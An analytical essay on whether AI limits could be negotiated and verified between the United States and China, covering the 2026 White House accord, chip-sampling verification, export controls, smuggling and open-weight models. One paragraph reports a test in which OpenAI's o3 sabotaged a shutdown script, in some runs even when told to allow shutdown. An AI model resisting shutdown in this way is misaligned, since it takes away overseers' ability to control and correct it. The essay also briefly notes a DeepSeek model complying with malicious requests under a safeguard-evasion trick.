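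On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not limit how capable a system may become.

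A few days earlier Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". At the Shenzhen summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In an interview that week, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, he said that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work on reasonable ones. His position seems to be roughly that AI systems should be tested before release but that there should be no cap on the most advanced ones, which would make these statements less contradictory than they sound.

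Limits on AI also face a legal obstacle that limits on missiles did not. Nixon could promise to freeze American missile silos because the government owned them. An American president who promised to stop large training runs would need a law giving him that power over private companies, and the accord does not provide one. Some members of Congress support such restrictions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a ban on superintelligence in November after Alexandr Wang published an essay on losing control of the technology. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote the plan for mutual assured AI malfunction.

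### The case against limits with China

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think a treaty would be worse than no treaty. They expect American companies to obey it, because American courts would enforce it, and Chinese companies to ignore it with their government's help. They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind and would gain by speeding up while everyone else slows down. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control.

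Their second argument works only if the first is true. If both sides really stopped, the country that was behind would stay behind, which is why China refuses to freeze its nuclear arsenal at present numbers. A slowdown helps a follower only if it cheats or can copy what already exists. So the case against a treaty depends on whether the United States would notice cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are weaker than they look. The two acknowledge that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so the treaty failed because those powers lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union did cheat, most famously with the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites detected it. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that arms treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about Soviet weapons is hard to reconcile with New START's inspections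 and data exchanges.

One proposed strategy is for the United States to deny chips, chip-making tools and talent to China and its partners while building as fast as possible. Its proponents expect these advantages to last five to ten years, and think good enforcement could bring that closer to ten. But the strategy depends on knowing where the chips are. The proponents' own account of smuggling shows that the United States does not know this, and a treaty that put inspectors in Chinese data centres would be one way to find out.

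Nor does the plan deal with a danger that they raise themselves. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. If that behaviour became serious in more capable systems, building faster would not help. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the paper, with their editing.)

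Anthropic wants a lead for a different reason. It argues that if Chinese companies are level with American ones, both will rush their products out and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also doubts Chinese safety practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. These differences are real, but Anthropic competes with those developers and would gain commercially from the controls it recommends, so its estimate of what controls can achieve deserves more scrutiny than the test results do.

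*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more modest claim from former American officials who favour talks, that discussing safety would give Washington some insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington could gain this insight even if Beijing were not trustworthy, as long as Beijing was willing to talk.

### What inspectors could see

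Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point is that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could see. A missile does not have this property. What an inspector could check depends a great deal on what a treaty limits.

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory records, registers, visits to sites | Chips already sold or smuggled |
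| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Smaller sites look like any other warehouse |
| Size of a training run | Records kept by the chips, repeat runs of a sample of the work | Needs access to the site, and secrets may leak |
| What a finished model can do | Tests by outside evaluators | The developer may hold back a better version |
| How people use a model | Records of requests, if the operator keeps them | Private copies leave no records |
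| Better training methods | Interviews, publications, whistleblowers | The knowledge fits in a person's head |

Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), compared AI with three kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with preparation, verifying limits on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. Somebody would have to invent affordable ways of checking the chips without exposing what companies or armies do with them. Governments would also have to build an incomplete inspection system early, with the authority to fill its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

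Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a check might work. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of a legal training run that matched them. Inspectors could then repeat parts of that run to see whether the record was genuine.

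Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 chips and the owner secretly uses 5,000 of them, or 5 per cent, for a banned run. If inspectors check 60 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 5,000 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the owner uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. The same logic applies to opening one Russian missile and counting its warheads.

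Sampling cannot detect chips that nobody declared. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and the register misses 1 per cent of them. The missing 100,000, busy half the time, could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant have the same problem. AI inspectors have one advantage, because missing chips are of little use for a big training run if they are in small batches in different cities, and a single site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide. Better methods of training across scattered sites would reduce that advantage.

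In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four co-authors describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these devices.

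This kind of verification works for projects that need thousands of chips, but it would not reveal a new training technique or what someone does with a copied model on a rented machine. A limit on frontier training is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on use, as long as frontier training stays large. Dodge and Hochberg go too far in concluding that hours of chip time are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because chips are the only item on their list that is a physical product shipped from a factory.

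### Chip controls as supplier controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear supplier controls. The most ambitious version was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and which sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Terms |
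|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 close allies | Almost no limits |
| Middle | Most other countries, about 120 | Roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, or twice that with a government agreement; trusted data-centre operators could have more |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | No sales of advanced chips |

At the usage assumed above, the middle group's cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed a country to perform 10²⁶ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-5, in about 23 days. The country would still have needed the skill, and would have had to devote every chip to one run. The cap would have stopped such countries from hosting the largest data centres but, as Toner's argument would predict, it could not have kept them from reaching a fixed level of capability for long.

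Many countries in the middle group disliked being there. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission publicly objected. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as countries with no American alliance. The rule also put controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted openly published models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the framework, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The government blocked sales to China of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for a share of the revenue. That December Trump said that China could buy the better H200. The H200 remains the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, although Bessent says they have ordered few, according to TechRadar's *Trump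 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

Chip controls work very differently from nuclear export controls. Selling a rival last year's chips can preserve a lead over it, but it does not keep a dangerous capability below a fixed line, because an H200 can train the same model whether or not a faster chip exists. A nuclear supplier would not sell a suspect state an old centrifuge just because better ones exist. American chip controls are mainly a tool in the competition between the two leading states, and their effects on other countries are incidental.

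Enforcement of chip export controls has been poor. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The wide range suggests that smuggling is poorly measured.

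The newest rule is meant to close the cloud loophole. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Commerce Department announced the rule three days before Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and on 1 December it accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*.

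Nuclear suppliers met to agree on a list, whereas the United States mostly writes the chip rules alone and then presses the Netherlands, Japan and others to follow. They do, some more willingly than others. On a visit to Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were his own country's decision and that an American bill to tighten sales of chip-making equipment to China should not pass, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site relaying a South China Morning Post report. His opinion matters more than most because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that no Chinese firm can yet replace.

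### What the excluded countries are offered

The NPT offered states something in return for giving up the bomb. Nobody has yet made a comparable offer on AI.

| | NPT | American chip policy | China's proposed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the country gives up | Nuclear weapons, and some privacy to inspectors | The freedom to resell chips or rent them to Chinese firms | Nothing specified |
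| What it gets | A right to peaceful nuclear technology | Permission to buy, which Washington can change | Shared technology and a say in the rules |
| What the leaders promise | Talks on disarmament | Nothing about their own systems | Cooperation in general terms |

The American offer is mainly commercial. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American chips and models, and many of them are happy to. But the United States can change the terms of a licence, so a country that built its hospitals and banks on American AI could face different terms after the next election. It also could not appeal to anything like Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits parties to pursue disarmament negotiations.

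The NPT was worthwhile for many countries because it restrained their neighbours, which matters less with AI. Indonesia gains little if Australia has no frontier AI model, because the systems it has most reason to fear are in California and Hangzhou. But every country gains if nobody releases a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, so countries would accept a promise not to release one more readily than a general ban on advanced chips.

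China has tried to benefit from the resentment. In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience with poorer states. Dodge and Hochberg call this a trick for setting the rules and speeding the flow of technology to China's friends. They point out that training and materials from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They may be right, but the offer would still appeal to a government that had just learned it was in the middle group.

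However, China's position has changed less than its tone suggests. It wants other countries to have a say, but it negotiates on AI incidents only with the United States, and it has moved to restrict exports of its hacking tools. The Netherlands, which is not among either side's closest partners on AI models, agreed with China on international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. Smaller powers seem likely to deal with both sides for as long as they can.

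### Why free models weaken the bargain

A supplier can demand a promise in return for something only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere. Suppose access to the best American models is worth 10 a year to some country, and a free Chinese model a few months older is worth 8. The American club then offers the country only 2 more, so it will refuse any condition whose burden exceeds 2. If Chinese companies stopped releasing free models, and the best remaining free model were worth 3, the club could ask for conditions with a burden of up to 7.

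DeepSeek's R1 showed how quickly open-weight models can spread. Within days or weeks of its release in January 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were all offering the Chinese model to their customers. No American export rule could have prevented this, since nothing left the United States. Companies that publish weights have the influence on an AI bargain that uranium sellers had on the nuclear one, and most of the important publishers are Chinese.

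So a diffusion track without China would ask countries to give something up for models they can download anyway. This is the best practical reason for Washington to include Beijing, and it holds even for people who share Dodge and Hochberg's view of the Chinese government. An agreement on which weights to withhold would not need a settlement on chips first, just as France joined the nuclear suppliers' talks without having signed the NPT. Gilad Abiri suggests a similar first step in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.
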